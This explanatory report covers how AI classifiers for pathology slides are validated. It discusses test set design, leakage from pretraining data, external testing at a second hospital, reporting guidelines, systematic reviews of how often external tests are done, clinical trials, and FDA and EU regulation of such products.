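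The patients should come from the setting where doctors will use the model, preferably as a consecutive series. Homeyer and colleagues suggest collecting every case over a period such as a year, including slides with artefacts if the software will have to handle them. This stops the team from leaving out difficult cases, but it requires many patients when the disease is rare. If 5% of patients have the disease, a test with 15 diseased patients needs about 300 consecutive patients. A design that needs fewer patients takes all the diseased patients from several years and a random sample of the others, then recalculates the predictive values at the clinic's prevalence.

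The reference diagnosis should be independent of the model. Riley and colleagues recommend checking whether the people who determined the outcome knew the model's inputs. Strict independence is often impossible in pathology, where the reference usually comes from the same slide that the model reads. Pathologists can at least make the diagnosis without seeing the model's output, and for some diagnoses a special stain or genetic test provides a separate check. Outlining regions on the slide needs similar care, because a pathologist who knows the diagnosis may choose a region that reveals it.

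A team may use test data only once, even if the first test reveals a fault that the team then corrects. For a rare disease, this may leave no patients for a second external test, since the first may have used the only ones available outside the training hospital. Homeyer and colleagues would ideally keep test data unpublished and have an independent body run the test.

### Slides used in pretraining

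Even when a team keeps its own training and test patients apart, its test slides may have been used to train the foundation model. The most likely source of overlap is The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA). *HistoFID* (Bhat, Lalwani and colleagues, 2026) compared the features of several foundation models and listed each model's training data. Phikon-v2 was trained on 460 million tiles from more than 100 public collections, including TCGA. Bhat and colleagues therefore used 2,119 slides from their own archive as their main reference and TCGA only for a secondary comparison.

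If a team trains a last layer on Phikon-v2 features from 60 of its own patients and tests it on TCGA, the test is external for the last layer but not for the features, because Phikon-v2 was pretrained on TCGA slides. Pretraining without labels does not reveal the test patients' diagnoses, but it does adjust the features to the stains and scanners used for their slides. The test may therefore miss part of the drop in performance that would occur at a new hospital. Bhat and colleagues avoided this overlap but did not measure its effect, which could be small. The risk is probably greater for models that learn from images with captions, because captions often name the diagnosis.

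Homeyer and colleagues advise against using published datasets as test sets in general, because a team can rarely rule out that these datasets influenced development. Private archives can also overlap with pretraining data. UNI2 was pretrained on slides from two Boston hospitals, so a test at either one would have the same weakness as a test of Phikon-v2 on TCGA. Even if developers do not publish their pretraining data, tissue taken after a foundation model's release cannot have been part of it. Older slides from the same hospital may have been, so a hospital that contributed no slides is a better test site.

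### Eighty patients at one hospital and forty at another

Suppose a team has 80 patients at hospital A, 30 with cancer, and 40 at hospital B, 15 with cancer. It can train on A and test on B, or pool all 120 patients and hold out each hospital in turn. The results below are invented.

In the first plan, the team makes all its choices by cross-validation within A, where the model classifies 72 of 80 patients correctly (90%). The team then trains the model on all 80 patients and runs the finished model once on B.

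The model classifies 34 of the 40 patients at hospital B correctly, or 85% (95% Wilson interval 71% to 93%). It finds 13 of the 15 cancers, a sensitivity of 87% (62% to 96%). These figures describe one finished model at one hospital. They are weak evidence on whether accuracy fell from 90%, because the standard error of the difference is at least 6.6 points, and the true change could be anything from a fall of 18 points to a rise of 8.

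In the second plan, holding out B repeats the first plan, with training on A and testing on B, and gives the same 34 of 40. Holding out A means training on the 40 patients from B and testing on the 80 from A. Suppose this second model classifies 64 correctly, or 80% (70% to 87%). Its lower score could come from the change of hospital or from having half as many training patients.

Adding the two results gives 98 of 120, or 82%, with an interval from 74% to 88%. The interval is narrower than in the first plan, but it describes an average over two models that nobody will use. The team would train the model it will use on all 120 patients, leaving none to test it on.

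The pooled model will probably do somewhat better at a new hospital than the two held-out scores suggest, because it learns from more patients and from both hospitals. Kleppe and colleagues measured the benefit of training on several cohorts, using networks that predict survival from slides of bowel cancer. They compared training sets of 979 patients with the same number of deaths, drawn either from four cohorts or from only the largest. The networks trained on patients from all four did better on an external cohort.

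Two hospitals cannot show how much accuracy varies between hospitals. If s is the standard deviation of the two accuracies, here 3.5 points, the usual 95% prediction interval for a third hospital is

82.5 ± 12.7 × s × √(1 + 1/2),

or 82.5% plus or minus 55 points. The factor of 12.7 is so large because two values say very little about a spread.

If the team has to report now how a finished model performs at another hospital, it should train on A and test on B. If a third hospital has agreed to test the model, pooling the data from A and B is better. Collins and colleagues generally advise using all available data for development and leaving external tests to later studies. The team can also test once on B, report the result, then retrain on all 120 patients and describe the new model as untested.

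Under either plan, the team should choose between candidate models only by cross-validation within the training hospital. With pooled data, the model is unlikely to learn to recognise the hospital, because the share of cancers is 37.5% at both hospitals.

### Can a model be "validated"?

Van Calster and colleagues argue that no prediction model is ever truly validated, because patients and measurements differ between places and change over time. One of their examples is a model that predicts death in hospital from covid-19, tested on 24 cohorts from 16 countries. The pooled AUC was 0.77, but the 95% prediction interval for a new cohort ran from 0.63 to 0.87. The interval for the ratio of observed to predicted deaths ran from 0.23 to 1.89, so a new hospital might have a quarter of the predicted deaths or almost twice as many.

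EuroSCORE, which predicts death after heart surgery, shows how a model's calibration can worsen over time. At the start of a study covering 2001 to 2011 in Britain and Ireland, the model predicted a mortality of 5.6%, and the observed figure was 4.1%. By the end it predicted 7.6%, while observed mortality had fallen to 2.8%. The AUC, which does not measure calibration, did not decline steadily.

Sperrin, Riley and colleagues (2022), in *Targeted validation*, conclude that a model can only be "valid for" a particular population and setting. In their example, a model for diagnosing heart attacks is developed and tested in Manchester. Those tests support its use there, but a London hospital would need its own test, and a test in Australia and New Zealand would be of little use to either city. If a hospital has no suitable data, its staff can examine how its patients differ from those in an existing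 test and reweight the test patients to resemble the hospital's. Sperrin and colleagues call this difference between patients a validation gap.

In *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation*, Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) go further and call for each hospital to test a model on its own patients before using it and regularly afterwards. The hospital would first run the model in silent mode, recording its outputs without showing them to doctors, and then fine-tune it on the data collected.

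These proposals improve on a single test followed by the label "validated", but a model developed on a small cohort still needs a test at a second hospital. Sperrin and colleagues accept internal validation alone mainly when the development data are large and already represent the intended patients, and a few dozen patients are not a large dataset. Local tests also need enough patients to detect a change. If accuracy at a hospital really fell from 90% to 80% between two years with 40 patients each, the fall would be only 1.3 times its standard error, too small to detect reliably. If the hospital fine-tunes the model on its silent-mode patients, it needs other patients for the test.

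The right test depends on where people will use the model. *Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications* recommends local tests on later patients for a model used in only one hospital, and tests at other hospitals for a model meant for wider use. Many pathology classifiers for rare diseases are meant for wider use, because most hospitals see too few patients to build their own.

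A small external test is also better at ruling a model out than at approving it. If the model in the example had classified only 22 of the 40 patients at hospital B correctly, the upper limit of the interval would be 69%, low enough to justify stopping or rethinking the project. With 34 correct, the team has a reason to test the model at a third hospital.

### Reporting and bias guidelines

The *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) is a 27-item checklist for studies that develop or test prediction models. It uses "evaluation" instead of "validation" to avoid ambiguity. Researchers who follow it report how they determined the test's sample size, how they chose any thresholds, and whether outcome assessors were blinded. They also describe how the test patients and setting differ from those used in development, and give confidence intervals. If they corrected for class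 imbalance, they explain why and state whether they recalibrated the model afterwards.

The checklist covers reporting, not conduct. A study can satisfy the items on protocols and registration by stating that it had neither.

PROBAST+AI (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) is a tool for judging whether a study's results are likely to be biased and whether they apply to the intended patients. It assesses model development and testing separately, with 16 questions on development and 18 on testing, according to *Traditional statistics and artificial intelligence-based prognostic models for predicting type 2 diabetes*, a review that used the tool. For testing, the review treats an answer of "no" or "probably no" as a sign of high risk of bias. The questions on analysis cover sample size and data leakage, according to *Explainable and Interpretable AI for Voice and Speech Analysis in Clinical Care*,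 another review that used the tool.

STARD-AI is the reporting guideline for studies of the diagnostic accuracy of AI-based tests, so it fits most pathology classifiers that give a yes-or-no answer. It came out in September 2025, after TRIPOD+AI. Rutjes (2026) introduced QUADAS-3, the matching tool for judging bias, in January 2026. Using it, reviewers now compare a study with an ideal accuracy trial and rate each estimate instead of the whole study, so the internal and external results in one paper can receive different ratings.

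## How well has clinical AI in pathology and imaging been validated?

Guidelines describe how researchers should test a classifier, and systematic reviews show how closely published studies follow them. In a systematic review, researchers search databases using a fixed procedure, collect the studies that meet their criteria and record the methods and results of each. If the studies are similar enough, researchers can combine their results into an average in a meta-analysis.

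### Reviews of pathology studies

*Artificial intelligence in digital pathology* (McGenity, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) reviews studies in which AI diagnosed any disease from whole-slide images. A search in June 2022 found 100 studies with more than 152,000 slides between them, and 48 gave enough data for a meta-analysis. The average sensitivity was 96.3% (95% interval 94.1% to 97.7%) and the average specificity was 93.3% (90.5% to 95.4%).

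Those averages are higher than the plain averages of the same results. The meta-analysis has 50 sets of results, because two of its 48 studies covered two diseases each. Their plain averages, calculated from the review's figures for each specialty, are about 92% for sensitivity and 89% for specificity. The difference is probably mainly because the meta-analysis averages log-odds instead of percentages. For example, sensitivities of 80% and 99% have a plain average of 89.5%, but averaging their log-odds and converting back to a percentage gives 95.2%. The pooled figure therefore describes a study in the middle of the range, and weak studies lower it less than they would lower a plain average.

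Most of the tests were small. Among studies that reported the number of test slides, the median was 113, but a few very large tests raised the mean to 822. If 56 of 113 slides showed cancer and a model found 54 of them, its sensitivity would be 96%, with a 95% Wilson interval from 88% to 99%.

McGenity and colleagues also judged each study with QUADAS-2, the predecessor of QUADAS-3, which covers the choice of patients, the test itself, the reference diagnosis and the timing. In 99 of the 100 studies, at least one area had a high or unclear risk of bias, or raised doubts about whether the study applied to the clinical question. Of the 48 pooled studies, 42 had a high or unclear risk of bias in the choice of patients and 33 in the AI test. Many had not selected cases at random or consecutively, or did not explain their selection. Others had no external test, or left it unclear whether training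 and test data overlapped. Overlap is a particular concern in the studies that scored tiles instead of slides, given the inflated performance that Bussola and colleagues measured.

In the review, models with an external test had an average sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 92%, compared with 91% and 87% for models without one. The two groups contain different models, and for many of the externally tested ones only the internal results were detailed enough to pool. The difference therefore does not show that models do better at other hospitals.

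Arun, Grosheva and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic scoping review of external validation studies of AI pathology models*, looked only at lung cancer. They found 239 papers published between January 2010 and October 2024 on developing and testing lung pathology models, and only about 10% of these reported an external test. Their final review covers 22 studies with external tests, with reported sample sizes from 20 to 2,115. Twelve of the tests had fewer than 500 samples, and three studies did not give a number.

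The models that distinguished types of lung cancer had average AUCs from 0.746 to 0.999. But only four of the 22 studies reported sensitivity or specificity, so for most of the models there is no evidence that a threshold chosen at one hospital works at another.

Ten of the 22 studies were case-control studies of archived slides. This design can cause spectrum bias, in which early or unusual cases are left out and the task becomes too easy. Arun and colleagues consider this a particular concern for lung cancer screening, which finds more early cancers than ordinary referral does. They rated 86% of the studies at high risk of bias in participant selection or study design. Only one study, with 20 samples, was clearly prospective, meaning that it collected its data after the research had been planned. They found no completed prospective cohort study or randomised trial, though one prospective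 study was recruiting patients.

In *Performance of externally validated machine learning models based on histopathology images*, Gonzalez, Nejat and colleagues (2023) found ten breast cancer studies with external tests among 2,011 records published up to February 2022. Most of the records were not about suitable models, so these figures do not give a rate of external testing. The search would also have missed any study that did not indicate an external test in its title or abstract. The diagnosis and classification models mostly had external accuracies above 87% and AUCs above 0.90. Gonzalez and colleagues rated two of the ten studies at high risk of bias because their external test sets were too small.

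### Imaging and other diagnostic tests

During the covid-19 pandemic, researchers published models faster than they could test them properly. *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate* (2021) reviews models that diagnosed covid-19 or predicted its course from chest X-rays and CT scans. The search covered January to October 2020 and found 2,212 studies, of which 415 remained after screening and 61 after a quality check. The reviewers concluded that none of the models was of potential clinical use, because of flaws in the methods or underlying biases.

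Reviews in other fields have also counted external tests. For radiology, AuntMinnie's *Most radiology AI studies lack proper validation* reports a count from 2019, and *Radiology artificial intelligence* gives another from a larger review. *Explainable artificial intelligence in dental imaging* (Al-Hammad, Khatatbeh and colleagues, 2026) covers only dental studies that also tried to explain the model's answers, for example with heat maps. *Machine Learning for Parkinson's Disease Biomarkers* (Pinto Neto and Pinho, 2026) covers models that detect Parkinson's disease from data such as brain scans, voice recordings and handwriting. *Diagnostic Performance of Machine Learning for Systemic Lupus Erythematosus* covers lupus, an autoimmune disease.

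| Field | Review | Studies with an external test |
|---|---|---|
| Lung pathology | Arun and colleagues | about 10% of 239 |
| Radiology, 2019 | AuntMinnie | 6% |
| Radiology | *Radiology artificial intelligence* | 169 (31%) |
| Dental imaging | Al-Hammad and colleagues | 2 of 61 (3%) |
| Parkinson's disease | Pinto Neto and Pinho | 20 of 264 (7.6%) |
| Lupus | *Diagnostic Performance of Machine Learning for Systemic Lupus Erythematosus* | 9 of 29 (31%) |

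The percentages are not strictly comparable, because each review used its own rules for which studies to include and what counted as external. In the larger radiology review, for instance, 60 of the 169 external tests used public data. Still, no more than about a third of studies in any of these fields tested a model on patients from another source, and the tongue-cancer review found only one such study in 13.

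Pinto Neto and Pinho's Parkinson's review gives the most detail on sample size. They could not assess all 2,046 candidate papers, so they mostly took the 50 most cited for each type of data. Median accuracy was 95.3% overall and between 91% and 97% for each type of data. They doubt that such different measurements could all identify the disease almost perfectly in new patients, and suspect that similar errors in method inflated all the results. One such error, also seen in pathology, is putting slices from the same person in both training and test data. They cite a critique of brain-scan studies in which this inflated accuracy by about 26 percentage points. Accuracy per person was about 67%.

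Among the 218 studies that gave a usable number of participants, the median was 105. Pinto Neto and Pinho judged a sample inadequate if it had fewer than 50 participants or fewer than 20 in the smaller group. For networks trained end to end on raw data, they required 500 participants. By these rules, 162 of the 264 studies (61.4%) had too few participants, and another 57 gave too little information to judge. The limit of 500 was their own choice, but changing it to 250 or 1,000 made little difference to the number of inadequate studies (155 and 167, respectively). Tsegaye and colleagues similarly found, in their review of cancer models, that most of the studies that could be checked were too small even for a regression.

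### How much performance falls in external tests

*Radiology artificial intelligence* compares internal and external results for 77 studies. Performance on external data was 6% lower on average, ranging from a 4% improvement to a 44% fall. The fall was 10% or less in 60 studies and larger in the other 17.

Yu, Mohajer and Eng (2022), in *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis*, found a similar result for 86 algorithms in 83 studies. According to AuntMinnie's *How generalizable are radiology AI algorithms?*, more than 80% of the algorithms did worse on external data, and 24% did substantially worse. *Can artificial intelligence pass the Fellowship of the Royal College of Radiologists*, which cites the review, gives 10% as the cut-off for a substantial drop. The two radiology reviews probably share some studies, so their results are not fully independent.

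Ten of the Parkinson's studies allowed a direct comparison. Performance fell in eight and rose in two. In one study of blood and other molecular markers, the AUC was 0.83 in cross-validation and 0.72 on patients from the University of Pennsylvania.

A fall of 6% is a poor guide for a pathology classifier trained on a few dozen patients, because the median study in the radiology review had 460. With fewer patients, the internal score is less precise and choosing the best of several models inflates it more, so a larger fall is likely. The 6% is also an average, so some models fail badly, and a hospital cannot know in advance whether it is buying one of them.

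In the lupus review, pooled sensitivity was 0.92 in the 20 studies with internal tests only and 0.90 in the nine with external tests. The two groups contain different models, so the small gap is weak evidence of how much any one model's sensitivity fell in external testing. For the externally tested models, the 95% prediction interval for sensitivity in a new study ran from 0.32 to 0.99, so a new model could plausibly miss about two-thirds of patients or almost none.

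### Limits of the reviews

Because reviews include only published results, every average in a review is too high if journals and authors favour high scores. Al-Hammad and colleagues name this publication bias as a limitation of their review. In the Parkinson's studies, accuracy tended to fall as the number of participants rose, as Varoquaux also found in brain imaging. The correlation was weak overall (−0.22), stronger among studies that relied mainly on internal cross-validation (−0.38) and absent among those with a single held-out set (−0.01).

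As in brain imaging, selective publication is only one possible explanation of this pattern. Pinto Neto and Pinho also recorded only the best model from each study, which adds selection bias when a team has tried many models. External results may be biased too, because a team whose model fails at a second hospital may leave that test out of the paper or not publish at all. The average fall of 6% may therefore be an underestimate.

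Meta-analyses also combine tasks that have little in common. The 50 results that McGenity and colleagues pooled included 14 from gastrointestinal pathology, with an average sensitivity of 93% and specificity of 94%. The eight from breast pathology averaged 83% and 88%, and neuropathology had a single model with a sensitivity of 100%. The overall average of 96.3% does not predict the result for any of these tasks, let alone for a rare muscle disease. Fathima, Narendran and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment of Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Oral Pathology*, nevertheless cite it without its caveats to support the view that some narrow diagnostic tasks are approaching technical maturity. McGenity and colleagues advise caution with any accuracy result from these studies, because nearly all the studies had areas of concern.

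A rating of high risk of bias means that a flaw could have distorted a study's result, but it does not show whether the flaw did so or by how much. The ratings also depend heavily on the rules. Pinto Neto and Pinho rated 259 of their 264 studies (98%) at high risk, under rules that gave this rating to any study without an external test. When they removed that rule, 215 studies (81%) remained at high risk. When they also removed the rule on sample size, the number fell to 119 (45%), and nearly all the other studies were rated "unclear" because the papers left out details.

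Pinto Neto and Pinho each rated the same 31 studies. They gave the same overall rating to 30 of them but agreed on only 53% of the individual questions behind the ratings. Many disagreements were slight, such as "no" against "probably no", and merging such answers raised agreement to 73%.

### Larger studies

The best pathology studies are much larger than the typical one. In 2019 Campanella and colleagues at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York published a study of 44,732 slides from 15,187 patients, about 140 times as many patients as Yoo and colleagues had. They trained their networks with slide-level labels alone. According to Mishra, Jayant and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Diagnostic Pathology*, the AUCs for prostate, skin and breast cancer were at least 0.98. The study showed that such weak labels can be enough with thousands of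 patients, but a team working on a rare disease does not have that many. Mishra and colleagues list the study's reliance on one institution and its limited external testing as weaknesses.

Another study in the same review used 57,220 images of cells from 43,688 patients at four hospitals. Its model, TORCH, predicts where a cancer started from cells in fluid around organs, with AUCs between 0.953 and 0.991. In bowel cancer, one study in McGenity and colleagues' review used data from 14 hospitals and other sources and had at least 13,838 test slides.

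Software that grades prostate cancer has also been tested on a large scale. The public PANDA competition used about 11,000 biopsy slides from several centres. Fathima and colleagues report an agreement of 0.862 between the software and experts, on a scale where 1 is perfect. They attribute the progress in prostate pathology to a fairly standard grading system and the large number of biopsies, neither of which helps with rare diseases. Even for prostate cancer, *Artificial Intelligence Versus Conventional Methods for NCCN Risk Stratification* reports that only a minority of studies tested their risk models on independent cohorts, although a few did so with thousands of patients on several continents.

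These studies are strong evidence that a network can recognise common cancers in archived slides. Most of them are retrospective, so they do not show what happens when a pathologist uses the software on new patients.

### Prospective and randomised studies

A prospective study can measure whether doctors make better diagnoses with AI than without it. Fathima and colleagues list one from 2025 in which several readers judged 500 slides of thyroid cells collected by needle. The readers' AUC for separating benign from malignant samples rose from 0.79 without AI to 0.88 with it. The cohort was small for such a study, and the result concerns diagnostic accuracy rather than patient outcomes.

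In a randomised trial, chance decides which patients' images doctors read with AI, so any other differences between the groups are due to chance. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Ultrasound* describes two such trials in heart imaging, which had different outcomes. In one, at a single centre, either AI or a sonographer made the first estimate of how well the heart pumps, and cardiologists reviewed it without knowing which. They made substantial corrections to the AI's estimates less often than to the sonographers'.

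In the second trial, PROTEUS, doctors at 20 British centres used ultrasound of the heart under stress to decide whether to refer patients for an invasive examination of the coronary arteries, and some of them had help from AI. The trial aimed to show that decisions with AI were non-inferior, meaning not worse than decisions without it by more than a margin fixed in advance, but it did not show this. This does not prove that AI made decisions worse, and the researchers suggested that AI might help centres with less experience. But the trial does show that good results on stored images may not lead to better decisions in a clinic.

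Trials in breast screening have been much larger. Sweden's MASAI trial enrolled more than 100,000 women, and radiologists who used AI found more cancers while doing far fewer readings. Screening suits trials of this size because many women have the same examination and breast cancer is common. For a disease with a few dozen patients at each centre, a randomised trial of a classifier would take many years, so a prospective series from several hospitals is more realistic.

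### What regulators require

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates AI that helps with diagnosis as a medical device. *Public evidence on AI products for digital pathology* (Matthews, McGenity and colleagues, 2024) describes three routes to market. Under the 510(k) route, the maker shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The De Novo route is for new types of device with low or medium risk. High-risk devices need premarket approval, the most demanding route.

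Paige Prostate, which marks areas of a prostate biopsy that may contain cancer, was authorised through the De Novo route in September 2021 and was the first AI pathology product to reach the US market. In the study behind the decision, 16 pathologists read 527 slides with and without the software, which improved their cancer detection by 7.3% on average. Matthews and colleagues found that it was still the only such product with US authorisation in 2024. A separate study, included in McGenity and colleagues' review, tested it on 661 slides from a hospital in Brazil.

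The De Novo decision also set rules for later products of the same type. Their makers must compare pathologists' readings with and without the software and check that its output is consistent across scanners and sites. The test must include enough cases from each relevant patient group to estimate performance in that group, and the FDA judges how many are enough. These rules are stricter than asking for a single accuracy figure from external testing, because they require evidence of how the software affects pathologists' readings.

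The European Union is tightening its rules for AI pathology software. Under the old directive, such software usually belonged to the lowest-risk class, so manufacturers could certify it themselves. The In Vitro Diagnostic Regulation, which has applied since May 2022, generally puts it in Class C, so an independent organisation, called a notified body, must review the evidence on safety and performance. A 2024 amendment extended the transition period, and Class C products certified under the old rules can now stay on sale until the end of 2028 if their manufacturers meet certain conditions. A hospital buying software in late 2026 may therefore choose between a product that a notified body has reviewed and one that only its manufacturer has assessed. The EU's AI Act will add duties for high-risk systems, including medical software that needs outside review, but lawmakers have postponed them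 until at least December 2027.

Regulators and health services generally ask for test data that represent the intended patients. Matthews and colleagues argue that this requirement is too vague, and that pathology needs specific standards for compiling test sets because staining and scanning differ widely between laboratories.

### Published evidence on authorised products

Matthews and colleagues looked for public evidence on AI products that read H&E slides and were authorised for sale in the European Economic Area or Great Britain by September 2023. They started with 400 companies and found 26 such products, made by 15 of them. Manufacturers had certified 24 themselves, and only two had approval under the new regulation. Nineteen of the 26 were for breast or urological pathology, so the market has concentrated on common cancers.

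Only 11 of the products (42%) had a peer-reviewed external test, and 10 (38%) had a peer-reviewed internal one. The external tests, including some in preprints, had about 15 to 6,500 patients. They typically used data from one to three sources, although four products had tests with data from more than 20. About two-thirds of the studies that named their scanners used only one type.

Companies funded or helped to write 19 of the 23 publications. Seven of the 15 products with any publication were authorised before the first one appeared. Matthews and colleagues cite a similar result in radiology, where a study found peer-reviewed evidence of efficacy for 36% of commercial products.

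A company that has published no study may still have tested its product, because the evidence it gave to regulators may be confidential. In 2024, European rules did not require companies to publish even a summary of that evidence, whereas the FDA publishes summaries of its decisions. Even when a study had been published, Matthews and colleagues could not always confirm that it tested the version of the algorithm on sale. Products also differ in what their tests cover. Fathima and colleagues describe a direct comparison of two authorised tools for finding cancer in lymph nodes, in which sensitivity was high for large deposits but lower for small ones.

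The FDA's summaries allow broader audits. Matthews and colleagues cite an analysis of AI devices of all kinds in which 28% reported a test at more than one site and 3% used prospective data. Such audits take a lot of reading, and *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models* describes an attempt to automate them. In a sample of 78 devices, the language model and human annotators gave the same number of test sites for 82% of devices, while the annotators agreed with one another about 91% of the time. The model is accurate enough to follow trends, but a hospital should still read the summary for the product it intends to buy.

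The most recent census, *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, covers all the AI devices that the FDA had authorised by December 5, 2025. It found that three had been tested on patient outcomes. The researchers used automated searches to find published outcome studies and links in the FDA's summaries to find registered trials. This would miss a trial that the summary does not link to and the search terms do not match, so the true number may be higher.
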